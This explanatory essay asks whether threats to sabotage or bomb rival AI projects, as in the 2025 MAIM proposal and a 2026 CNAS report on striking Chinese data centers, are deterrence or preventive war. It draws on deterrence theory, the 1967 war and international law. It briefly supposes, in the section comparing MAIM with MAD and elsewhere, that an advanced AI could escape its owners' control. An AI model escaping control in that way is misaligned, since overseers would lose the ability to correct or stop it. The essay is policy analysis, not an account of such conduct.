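# Threats Against Rival AI Projects: Deterrence or Preventive Attack?

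## Deterrence, preemption and prevention: what the terms mean

Since 2025, several strategists have proposed that states threaten to disable a rival's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) projects by sabotage, cyberattack or bombing. They fear what one state could do if it were first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of them call such threats deterrence, and the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name from the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Critics call it preventive war. Both terms can fit the same policy, because deterrence is the purpose of the threat and a preventive attack is what follows if the threat fails. The label matters because governments treat deterrence as an ordinary part of peacetime defense, while most regard a preventive attack as aggression.

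### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, argues that a defender's preparations matter only to the extent that they change the thinking of the state they are meant to deter, and that would-be aggressors act out of desperation as often as out of opportunism.

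In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, his term for using threats or force to make an adversary do something or stop something it has already begun. A state that deters lays its minefield or stations its troops and then waits, ideally forever, leaving the adversary to decide whether anything happens. A state that compels usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the adversary gives way, so it needs a deadline and a form of pressure it can bear for that long. Giving in to compellence is also more humiliating, because a government that dismantles something under threat does so publicly, while one that never crosses a line can say it never meant to.

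In Schelling's account, the common demand that an adversary stop what it is already doing falls between deterrence and compellence. It looks like deterrence, but the adversary has to change its behavior, and the threatener may have to begin the punishment before anyone believes the threat. A threat is therefore easier to make work against a weapons program that does not yet exist than against one in its fifth year.

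Any such threat also needs an assurance, a promise not to harm a target that complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives someone a choice only if stopping keeps them safe. A state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and Schelling pointed out that it has a reason to do the forbidden thing faster.

The target also has to know where the red line is, meaning the act or threshold that the threatener has said will trigger a response. Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, argues that deterrence works best when red lines are unambiguous, long established and tied to vital interests, and less well when a government has to put threats together quickly for a one-off situation. Activities that grow gradually are especially hard to deter with a red line. Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go in the water but sits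 on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, never giving the parent a clear moment to object.

### Punishment, denial and the second strike

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens to respond to an act with harm, such as nuclear retaliation or severe sanctions. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, for example by putting enough troops in the path of an invasion to defeat it. Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, because an aggressor can see the troops but may doubt that the defender will run the risks of punishing it. Snyder did not consider the distinction absolutely sharp, since troops who block an invasion also hurt the invader.

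Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, uses a formula from the political scientist Alexander George for the point at which deterrence is likely to succeed:

*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

Here *p* is the probability that the deterring state retaliates, *C* the cost to the aggressor, *R* the further damage it risks and *B* the benefit it hopes to gain. Solving for *p* gives *p* > *B* / (*B* + *C* + *R*). If *C* + *R* is nine times *B*, the probability of retaliation must exceed one in ten, and if they are equal, it must exceed one half. Yamashita uses the same terms to compare Snyder's two types, and says that punishment generally combines great damage with a low probability that the defender will carry it out, while denial combines less damage with a high probability.

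The assurance is missing from this formula, which puts the value of holding back at zero, as if a state that complied could count on peace. Schaub (2009) frames the choice more fully: the adversary compares what it expects from complying with what it expects from defying. Suppose, then, that the target thinks it will suffer the same damage with probability *q* even if it complies. The condition becomes

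(*p* − *q*)(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

and once *q* equals *p* the left side is zero. At that point no threat deters, however terrible it is.

Snyder also distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defense, which reduces its capability to do harm. Removing that capability by force is neither punishment nor denial. Schelling classed disarming an enemy by direct action as "forcible offense", because it succeeds without any decision by the victim. It is easily confused with denial, but denial works beforehand, by leading a government to decide against an attempt it expects to fail, whereas bombing a laboratory works even if the government's intentions have not changed.

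AI strategists appeal to the nuclear model of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD depends on this ability to retaliate. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research corporation RAND for the US Air Force, describes how the strategist Albert Wohlstetter came to see this in the 1950s. Bombers were then the only means of delivering a US nuclear attack. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who feared such an attack might have tried to limit the damage by destroying the bombers based near the Soviet Union before they took off. Vulnerable weapons like these threaten the other side without reliably deterring it, because the enemy has a reason to strike first and their owner has a reason to use them before losing them.

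The remedy was a secure second strike, meaning retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so that neither could hope to escape retaliation by striking first. Under MAD, each side leaves the other's arsenal intact and retaliates only after an attack. Weapons designed to destroy an enemy's forces before it can use them threaten its ability to retaliate, and RAND notes that their critics thought them likely to make crises more dangerous for this reason.

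### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is a first strike made in the belief that the adversary is about to attack. A preventive attack is made when no enemy attack is imminent, because the state expects that fighting or facing the adversary later would be worse. RAND summarizes the difference as wanting to strike first rather than second versus wanting to fight sooner rather than later. States usually consider preventive attacks because the balance of power is shifting, for example when a rival is growing faster or nearing a new weapon.

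The outbreak of the First World War shows both motives. German leaders had a preventive motive, because they thought a great war was inevitable and that industrialization would soon make Russia too strong to defeat (they overestimated its pace), so war in 1914 looked better to them than war later. Once the July crisis had begun, Germany, Russia and France also had a preemptive motive. Each wanted to move before the others could, because faith in the offensive was widespread.

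Preemption and prevention call for different knowledge. A government considering preemption has to assess forces that already exist, and the hardest part is telling whether visible preparations mean the enemy has decided to attack. A government considering prevention has to forecast what a rival will be able to do years later. It tends to infer the rival's intentions from general beliefs about the rival's regime or leaders rather than from intelligence about an actual plan. Preventive wars are also much more common. RAND lists eight among the major powers since 1792 and cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three preemptive wars of any kind since 1815.

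RAND treats preemptive and preventive attack as two ends of a continuum it calls anticipatory attack. Both are "offensive strategies carried out for defensive reasons". Toward the preventive end, the threat is less immediate, the time pressure is usually lower and the legal case is weaker. These factors do not always change together. Before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it feared a distant danger but believed it would soon lose the chance to remove it. RAND concludes that the label may not be very important in such mixed cases. That is sensible advice for a military planner, but the label matters a great deal to a government that has to defend the strike to other states.

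Anticipatory attack covers more than war. RAND counts the 1990 assassination of Gerald Bull, an engineer who was developing a "supergun" for Iraq, as an example, so a single act of sabotage can qualify. But RAND limits the term to attacks by states that expect armed aggression or think it unacceptably likely. It excludes attacks meant only to halt a relative decline, which many scholars of war would call preventive. The scholars' wider usage suits the AI debate better, because a government may fear a rival's dominance without expecting an invasion. On either usage, anticipatory attack is an alternative to deterrence in RAND's scheme, because the attacker has stopped trying to persuade the rival.

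### Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967

Nearly everyone who writes about preemption uses Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967 as an example. Keller and Mitchell's *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication* calls it a textbook case, and RAND describes the Six-Day War as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the previous hundred years.

The crisis began on the Syrian border. On April 7, 1967, Israeli aircraft shot down six Syrian fighters, and Israeli leaders then made threatening statements. On May 13 the Soviet Union warned Egypt that ten to twelve Israeli brigades were massing to invade Syria. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his chief of staff to check. The chief of staff found nothing to confirm the report, but Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai Peninsula. Nasser demanded that the United Nations withdraw its force from the border, and on May 22 he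 announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. He put the chance of war after the closure at over 50 percent. Israel regarded the closure as a cause for war.

Israel mobilized and waited for three weeks while its diplomats sought American help. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol believed that the first five minutes would decide a war and that the outcome would depend on who hit the other's airfields first. The cabinet voted for war on June 4. The next morning Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, then did the same to Syria's.

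Historians dispute whether there was an Egyptian attack to preempt. RAND's case study quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who finds general agreement that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war but drifted into one through brinkmanship. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, thought at the time that Nasser was trying to avoid war. Some Israeli motives were also closer to prevention. Military leaders objected to an American plan to break the blockade with an international fleet because it would not restore Israel's power to deter, and on June 2 the new defense minister, Moshe Dayan, widened the objective from limited aims to destroying the Egyptian military.

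But preemption depends on what the attacker believes. Egyptian aircraft had twice photographed the reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons, and some Israeli decision-makers took this to mean that a raid was imminent. An Egyptian army was also in Sinai, so their fear had some basis. The war therefore falls toward the preemptive end of the continuum if we judge it by what Israelis believed, but much further from that end if we judge it by what Nasser intended. Since the standard example is still hard to classify decades later, officials in the middle of a crisis are unlikely to classify an attack more reliably.

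### Imminence, from the Caroline to Article 51

A threatened attack is imminent when it is so near that no other means of averting it remains. The legal test comes from a British raid in December 1837 on the *Caroline*, an American steamer used by rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces boarded it on the American side of the Niagara River, attacked the people on board, set it on fire and sent it over the Falls. One man died on the dock, and it is unclear whether anyone else did.

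Britain claimed self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in an 1841 letter that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Webster repeated the formula in 1842 to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton. Lawfare recounts that the two governments agreed on the law and accepted that they differed on the facts. Forcese, in *The Law of the Day*, breaks the test into necessity, proportionality and imminence. In *The Merits of the Case*, he finds that scholars still disagree about whether the raid met it. Some lawyers also doubt that Webster meant to lay down a general rule, though most of those who accept a right to strike first now treat his words as one.

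Article 51 of the United Nations Charter of 1945 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Read plainly, this means a state must wait until it is attacked. Some lawyers reply that the article does not mention the older customary right and so leaves it intact. Keller and Mitchell write that Article 51 implicitly recognizes anticipatory self-defense, but its wording does not support that. RAND more cautiously judges that most commentators accept a right to strike against an imminent attack, but acknowledges that commentators disagree about which view is the majority's.

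A strike against an imminent threat is usually lawful, while a strike against a more distant one usually is not, for two reasons. First, force in self-defense is lawful only when no reasonable alternative exists, and a distant threat leaves time for diplomacy, economic pressure, an appeal to the UN Security Council or waiting to see whether things improve. Second, evidence of a distant threat is weaker. The central difficulty in Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* is that a state acting in anticipation has to prove something that has not happened yet. An army on the border is poor proof, but it is better than a forecast of what a rival may want in ten years. One exception is that the Security Council could in principle authorize a preventive attack, but RAND thinks the Council is extremely unlikely ever to do so.

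Webster's formula, read literally, is so strict that even Israel's decision to strike first in 1967 is hard to justify under it, because the cabinet debated for three weeks and so had time to deliberate. The diplomacy of those weeks is also Israel's best evidence that it had run out of other means. Governments and lawyers have since tried to loosen the test, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

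### Four questions for any case

Four questions help to place a threat or a strike among these terms.

1. How near was the feared harm? An attack expected within days points toward preemption. A capability that a rival may have in some years, and may then misuse, points toward prevention.

2. Could the target escape the strike by restraint? If it could, and knew it, the threat had the assurance that deterrence needs. The answer can be mixed. Reopening the Straits of Tiran would have removed Israel's stated cause for war in 1967, but it would not have satisfied the Israeli officers who wanted to restore their country's power to deter.

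3. How did the actor expect the threat to work: by punishing, by denying or simply by disabling? Israel's air strike of June 5 was meant to disable. It changed what Egypt could do, and it would have succeeded militarily whatever Nasser thought about it.

4. What did the actor call it? Names are weak evidence of what a policy is, but good evidence of what its makers need others to believe. In 1966 Nasser said that Egypt would answer an Israeli atomic bomb with "preemptive war", although a war to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon is a preventive one. Keller and Mitchell explain the attraction of the swap: "preventive war" is a phrase in bad repute, and a government that says "preemptive" borrows the legitimacy of self-defense.

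## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the 2025 proposal, and the charge that it is preventive war

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They were partly answering a call for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence before anyone else. They thought rival states would sabotage such a project, so they proposed a strategy that combined MAIM with two familiar policies, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening domestic industries such as chipmaking.

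### Why rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project

According to the MAIM proposal, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. If the state keeps control, it could invent weapons that nobody else can match. In a podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks gave the examples of missile defenses that weaken an adversary's nuclear retaliation and sensors that reveal where submarines are hiding. Either would erode the second strike on which MAD depends. If the state loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the state's allies. Promises of peaceful use would not be enough to reassure rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort from such a promise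 by the United States.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts that a small lead would grow very quickly once a state begins an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research to build their successors. Hendrycks asked Frazier and colleagues to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000, each working at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become decisive. The paper therefore singles out recursion as a bid for dominance and accepts most other AI development.

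Their next premise is that such projects are easy to disable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

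The paper concludes from these premises that states will disable a rival's project rather than submit to its owner, and that because every government can foresee this, none will try to dominate the others. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the summary that Hendrycks (2025) posted to announce the paper, says that the world is already approaching a condition in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

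In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney recasts the argument as three claims about China and the United States, assuming the US is ahead. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. The third is that the US will then back down because it does not want to risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent, and each of the other two about 60 percent if the claims before it hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

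These are one researcher's guesses, but their structure affects whether "deterrence" is the right label. In Delaney's second claim, China launches the attacks. If deterrence had worked, the prospect of attacks would have made launching them unnecessary. Delaney does point out that the US might decide not to race if it expected to be the one to back down, but his 25 percent also covers futures in which the threat fails and the attacks succeed.

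### The escalation ladder and the stabilizing measures

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks" and places them on an escalation ladder of increasing severity. Espionage, the lowest rung, damages nothing but lets a state learn what its rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by overt cyberattacks and then possible kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks on data centers. The paper describes kinetic strikes as probably unnecessary. On the highest rung, in dire circumstances, states resort to broader hostilities and threaten assets unrelated to AI. One reader who promoted Hendrycks's post on the forum LessWrong praised its candor about strikes on data centers, which many people in AI policy avoid mentioning.

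An escalation ladder gives the target several chances to back down. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, adds a second use. The attacker does not know which attacks will work, so it has to try the milder ones to find out whether it needs the harsher ones. An attacker using the ladder this way is already trying to stop the project by force, which is close to what Schelling called compellence.

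"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends several measures to keep this arrangement stable. One is to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer civilians and be less likely to start a wider war. Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, in which each side aims at the other's military bases and spares its cities. The humanitarian point is sound, but the comparison is awkward for a proposal modeled on MAD, because MAD depends on each side being able to retaliate, and weapons aimed at an enemy's forces can undermine that ability.

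A second measure is to leave the projects open to sabotage by other great powers. Hendrycks would protect them against terrorists and disloyal employees, but he told Frazier and colleagues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, hurt American competitiveness and make the situation less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which accepts that MAIM is a form of deterrence, argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. By contrast, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

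The third measure is inspection. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other look at things they might have kept secret, and suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies with an agreement. States would use the threat of maiming to obtain this access. MIRI's Abecassis objects that the reasoning is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only by threatening to punish a crossing that it cannot yet detect. He argues that the state would have to threaten other targets instead, which he calls blackmail. Whether or not he is right, demanding that a state open its laboratories or be attacked is compellence.

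### Preventive sabotage, preemption and deterrence

MAIM's proponents describe it sometimes as an attack and sometimes as a threat. In the summary that Hendrycks posted, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", and the result is a "potentially stable deterrence regime". In another version of the same summary, states threaten sabotage "for deterrence". Their op-ed in TIME that week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* includes both, saying rivals would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage". The center's campaign page for the paper refers to "the threat of preventive sabotage". This last phrase is the most exact, because the threat is intended to deter and the threatened action is a preventive attack.

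Action under MAIM fits the standard definition of "preventive" well, because a state acts when no enemy attack is imminent. It also fits RAND's narrower usage, which requires a fear of armed aggression, if the state thinks its rival will keep control of the AI and use it for conquest. The case is different if the state fears that its rival will lose control of the AI, because the rival then intends no attack. An accident can be a reason to act early, but neither "preemptive" nor "preventive" was coined for accidents.

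By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were using a new word for MAIM, writing that it "represents AI preemption" and comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also say that powerful states would regard a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat. But they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they say gives rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". That would also give rivals plenty of time to negotiate, so the threat would not be imminent in the usual sense. The best argument for calling MAIM preemption is that the chance to stop a superintelligence may disappear once it exists, which is how Israel reasoned about Osirak.

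Hendrycks and Khoja use the phrase "preventive war" only for something they want to avoid. They write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. So they use "preemption" to mean limited sabotage of an AI project and "preventive war" to mean a large open conflict, though both are preventive by the standard distinction.

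"Deterrence" is harder to test, because Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. It could still deter by denial, since a government might abandon a project simply because it expects saboteurs to ruin it. They also say that the target need not know who attacked it. Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but it weakens the assurance that a state can avoid further attacks by showing restraint. A state that cannot tell who sabotaged its data center, or why, cannot know what it would have to give up to prevent the next attack.

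Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM would be useful against a rival that nothing could deter. Other states could use escalating sabotage to show how far they would go, steer the rival toward less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. Most of these benefits come from pressure or force, so they may be good reasons to adopt the policy, but they are not evidence that it deters.

### How closely MAIM resembles MAD

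Hendrycks, one of MAIM's inventors, has since played down the comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD) that the name invites. He told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that the real similarity was that each side is vulnerable to the other. Wildeford and Delaney took the comparison more seriously in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists seven features that made MAD effective and looks for each in MAIM.

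| What made MAD work | Does MAIM have it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? |
|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of nuclear weapons | No. AI improves gradually, with no equivalent moment. |
| Attacks that the other side can see coming | No. States may hide their projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do. |
| Certainty about who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. |
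| Retaliatory forces that survive a first strike | Unclear. Nobody knows what future AI attacks could destroy. |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Unclear. A state could rebuild data centers or move the work elsewhere. |
| Weapons that stay under their owners' control | Unclear. An advanced AI might escape. |
| A shared understanding of the situation | No, or not yet. |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence, when its purpose is to disable a project before it can do harm. They are right about the survival of retaliatory forces, which matters only to a state that plans to retaliate. Their answer does not help with the first two rows, because a state that plans to disable a project must still find it and decide when it has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a vacuous threshold such as "AGI" would not work, but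 they think deterrence can survive some ambiguity. They also observe that MAD lasted even though its assumptions came under strain.

Their answer also concedes the fact that the most serious objection depends on. Mazarr (2026) argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, the nuclear peace lasted because leaders on both sides recognized that a first strike would be futile. MAIM would make a first strike the normal means of enforcement and keep its targets exposed so that the strike could succeed.

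MAIM inverts MAD most clearly in what each side leaves vulnerable. MAD protected the missiles and left the cities exposed, whereas MAIM exposes the data centers that the other side fears. Destroying a rival's data centers disarms it, at least for a while, which Schelling called forcible offense. Under MAIM, states also threaten to respond to research rather than to an attack.

Mazarr admits that the Cold War did not fully fit the theory, since both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for striking first. His point still holds, because those experiments worked against MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja could drop the analogy without weakening their argument about incentives, but they could no longer cite the Cold War as evidence that the arrangement can be stable.

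### Whether sabotage would amount to war

Mazarr also describes MAIM as a threat of preventive war. "Preventive" is correct, though Mazarr sometimes writes "preemptive" for the same strikes. Whether "war" is correct depends on where the attack falls on MAIM's escalation ladder. A missile attack on another great power's data centers would be an act of war by any ordinary standard. A covert operation that ruins a few weeks of work would probably not start a war, though RAND would still call it an anticipatory attack.

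Mazarr uses the larger word because he thinks small attacks would not be enough. He argues that neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither could trust its intelligence enough to justify starting a war. MIRI's Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. He classes the sabotage of an AI project as denial and broader hostilities as punishment. He argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that a delay will not deter a government that expects to dominate the world or be dominated. The threat would therefore have to include punishment, which carries a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

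Wildeford and Delaney describe a scenario in which the owner of the AI project practices deterrence and the state carrying out MAIM is the aggressor to be deterred. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering a MAIM attack would have to take that seriously, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The US could also harden its projects (deterrence by denial) and promise massive retaliation (deterrence by punishment). In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues likewise called the MAIM threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and may count as an act of war.

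### Whether the impulse to strike already exists

The main defense of MAIM is that the danger exists without it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence whatever strategists recommend, and that poor information could make them strike early or by mistake. They argue that warnings, agreed steps of escalation, inspection and remote data centers would bring this "unstructured preemption" closer to deterrence. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could build a system they can verify.

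The proposal combines a forecast with a recommendation, and Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the two. A reply posted under their article concedes that the paper could have been clearer and separates them. The forecast is that states have the means and motive to cripple a rival's project. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable to rivals even as technology makes those projects easier to hide or protect.

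The recommendation makes the most sense if governments are going to attack AI projects anyway, as forecast, because it is then better that they give warning first and that the targets stand far from cities. Otherwise, teaching governments to make such threats would create the danger that MAIM is supposed to contain. Mazarr (2026) finds that neither the US nor China seems to think this way so far, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not believe China was discussing the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement, because spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology are already part of their job.

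A state can plan to disrupt a rival's AI project without being willing to risk war over it. Delaney lists policies for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race, including making China more aware of, and more worried about, the risks of racing to superintelligence. Supporters would not need that policy if China's motive to act were already secure. The reader who promoted Hendrycks's post made a related complaint that Hendrycks and his co-authors present what they want to happen as inevitable and so risk a self-fulfilling prophecy.

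### Four answers, three of them unsettled

The feared harm is several steps away. A rival would have to begin a recursion, achieve superintelligence through it, and then either use the superintelligence against others or lose control of it. MIRI's Abecassis points to forecasts in which a recursion moves too fast for anyone to detect and respond to, which would leave less time for other remedies and push MAIM toward the preemptive end of the continuum. Delaney gives a reason to doubt the last step, since dozens of nuclear warheads might survive even an AI-assisted attempt to disable them all. How near the harm is therefore depends on how fast a recursion would move and how much military advantage it would bring, and neither is known.

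In principle, a target could avoid attack by stopping short of the red line. The line's position is disputed, but Hendrycks says the target could go on competing in robotics, chips and drones. In practice, whether restraint would protect it depends on how the threatening state behaves. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which people play out a future crisis, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret while both kept building. If a state expects sabotage whatever it does, *q* in the earlier condition for deterrence (the chance of being attacked despite complying) is close to *p*. Delaney adds that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the US would probably escalate.

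The threat's lower rungs disable a rival's project, while the highest punishes the rival. The threat of sabotage also deters by denial if the target expects its project to fail. This depends on whether sabotage can stop a project or only slow it. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even kinetic strikes, halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is small. By contrast, Delaney notes that computing power is now very concentrated, and that defending it would slow the leader, giving a rival time to catch up. If sabotage only slows a project, the threat has to rely on its highest rungs, where Mazarr's phrase "preventive war" fits best.

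What to call MAIM is the one question here whose answer does not depend on future facts. Its proponents call it deterrence, though they have called the attacks both preventive and preemptive. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments consider training an AI legitimate and firing missiles at a data center unacceptable, and calling the policy deterrence helps with that problem. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments' views to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

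## The 2026 call to plan strikes on Chinese data centers

MAIM depends on the rival knowing about the threat in advance. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, recommends that the United States study how it might stop a Chinese AI project by force, but does not recommend threatening to do so. Stokes helps run Indo-Pacific research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and worked on national security in the Obama White House. His report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. AI could meet that definition and still be less capable than the superintelligence that MAIM's proponents fear.

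Stokes assumes a world in which AGI exists or soon will, without predicting that it will arrive. He follows the United States and China through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. An American strike would come in the second or third phase, with China ahead.

### What Stokes asks the government to prepare

Only one of the nine recommendations in the CNAS report concerns stopping China by direct intervention. Under that recommendation, the government would run a "scenario exercise" to find out at what point and how it might step in to keep China from developing AGI. The other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with China on AI and finding better ways to track progress toward AGI. The executive summary does not mention bombing.

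Stokes goes further elsewhere, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article. He wants the US government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures could keep China from reaching AGI first. If a "surprise technological breakthrough", perhaps growing out of China's strength in robotics, brought China to AGI or close to it, he thinks Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system.

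At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would also have to work out which facilities to hit, which weapons to use, and how likely the strikes would be to start a general war.

Some coverage presented this request for planning as a call for war. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributes the command in the title to Stokes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, uses a more careful headline but opens by describing the idea as simply bombing the data centers "to smithereens". CNAS's own newsletter (2026) understates the proposal by presenting the report as a study of choices and risks and leaving out the strikes. Stokes seriously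 proposes that the government be ready to decide on a strike, but he does not say that it should launch one.

The Star describes strikes made before China has AGI as "preventive". This fits the standard distinction, since no Chinese attack would be imminent. Strikes made after China had AGI would usually be preventive too, unless China were about to use the system in an attack. The report's summary uses the verb "intervene", which could mean anything from diplomacy to bombing and does not imply self-defense.

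### Theft, sabotage and bombing

Stokes considers some options more dangerous than others. Wilkins quotes him on the options open to a "laggard state", which include sabotaging the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because governments already treat some of them as normal behavior short of war. He notes that conventional munitions can destroy data centers, but says bombing them would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

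His view of cyberattacks may be too hopeful. The cyberattacks that governments tolerate are mostly spying and limited disruption. The American nuclear warning of 2018 about damaging cyberattacks suggests that a government would not tolerate an operation that wrecked its country's most important technology project.

Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI. He argues that China's own alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify this legally and normatively, though he concedes that for decades US intelligence has not been organized to collect technological secrets. A successful theft would leave both countries with AGI, whereas a successful strike would leave neither with it, at least for a time. The option of theft also weakens the legal case for bombing, because a state that could catch up by stealing has an alternative to force.

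Data centers have recently been attacked, though not in peacetime. The Intercept (2026) reports that in March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon-owned data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing structural damage and cutting power to Amazon's equipment. It was the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. The attack confirms that such buildings are easy to damage, but it is a poor guide to what would follow an American strike on China, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, whereas the United States would be starting one.

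William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, made that objection to the article The Star reprinted. He warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also said that striking them over how China "might or might not" use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". This second point, about evidence, would hold even if China had no nuclear weapons.

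### When a strike would be worth its risks

The assessments that Stokes wants from the agencies correspond to the terms of a simple inequality. Let *h* be the probability that Chinese AGI would do the United States some grave harm if nobody stopped it, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *s* be the share of this risk that a strike would remove, *w* the probability that the strike would start a war, and *W* the cost of the war. Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, striking is better than waiting only if

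*h* × *s* × *H* > *w* × *W*

Suppose *h* is 20 percent and a strike would remove half the risk. If the war would be as bad as the harm, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 10 percent. That condition is hard to meet against a nuclear power. Intelligence on China's program bears mainly on *h*, the choice of targets and weapons on *s*, and the study of escalation on *w*.

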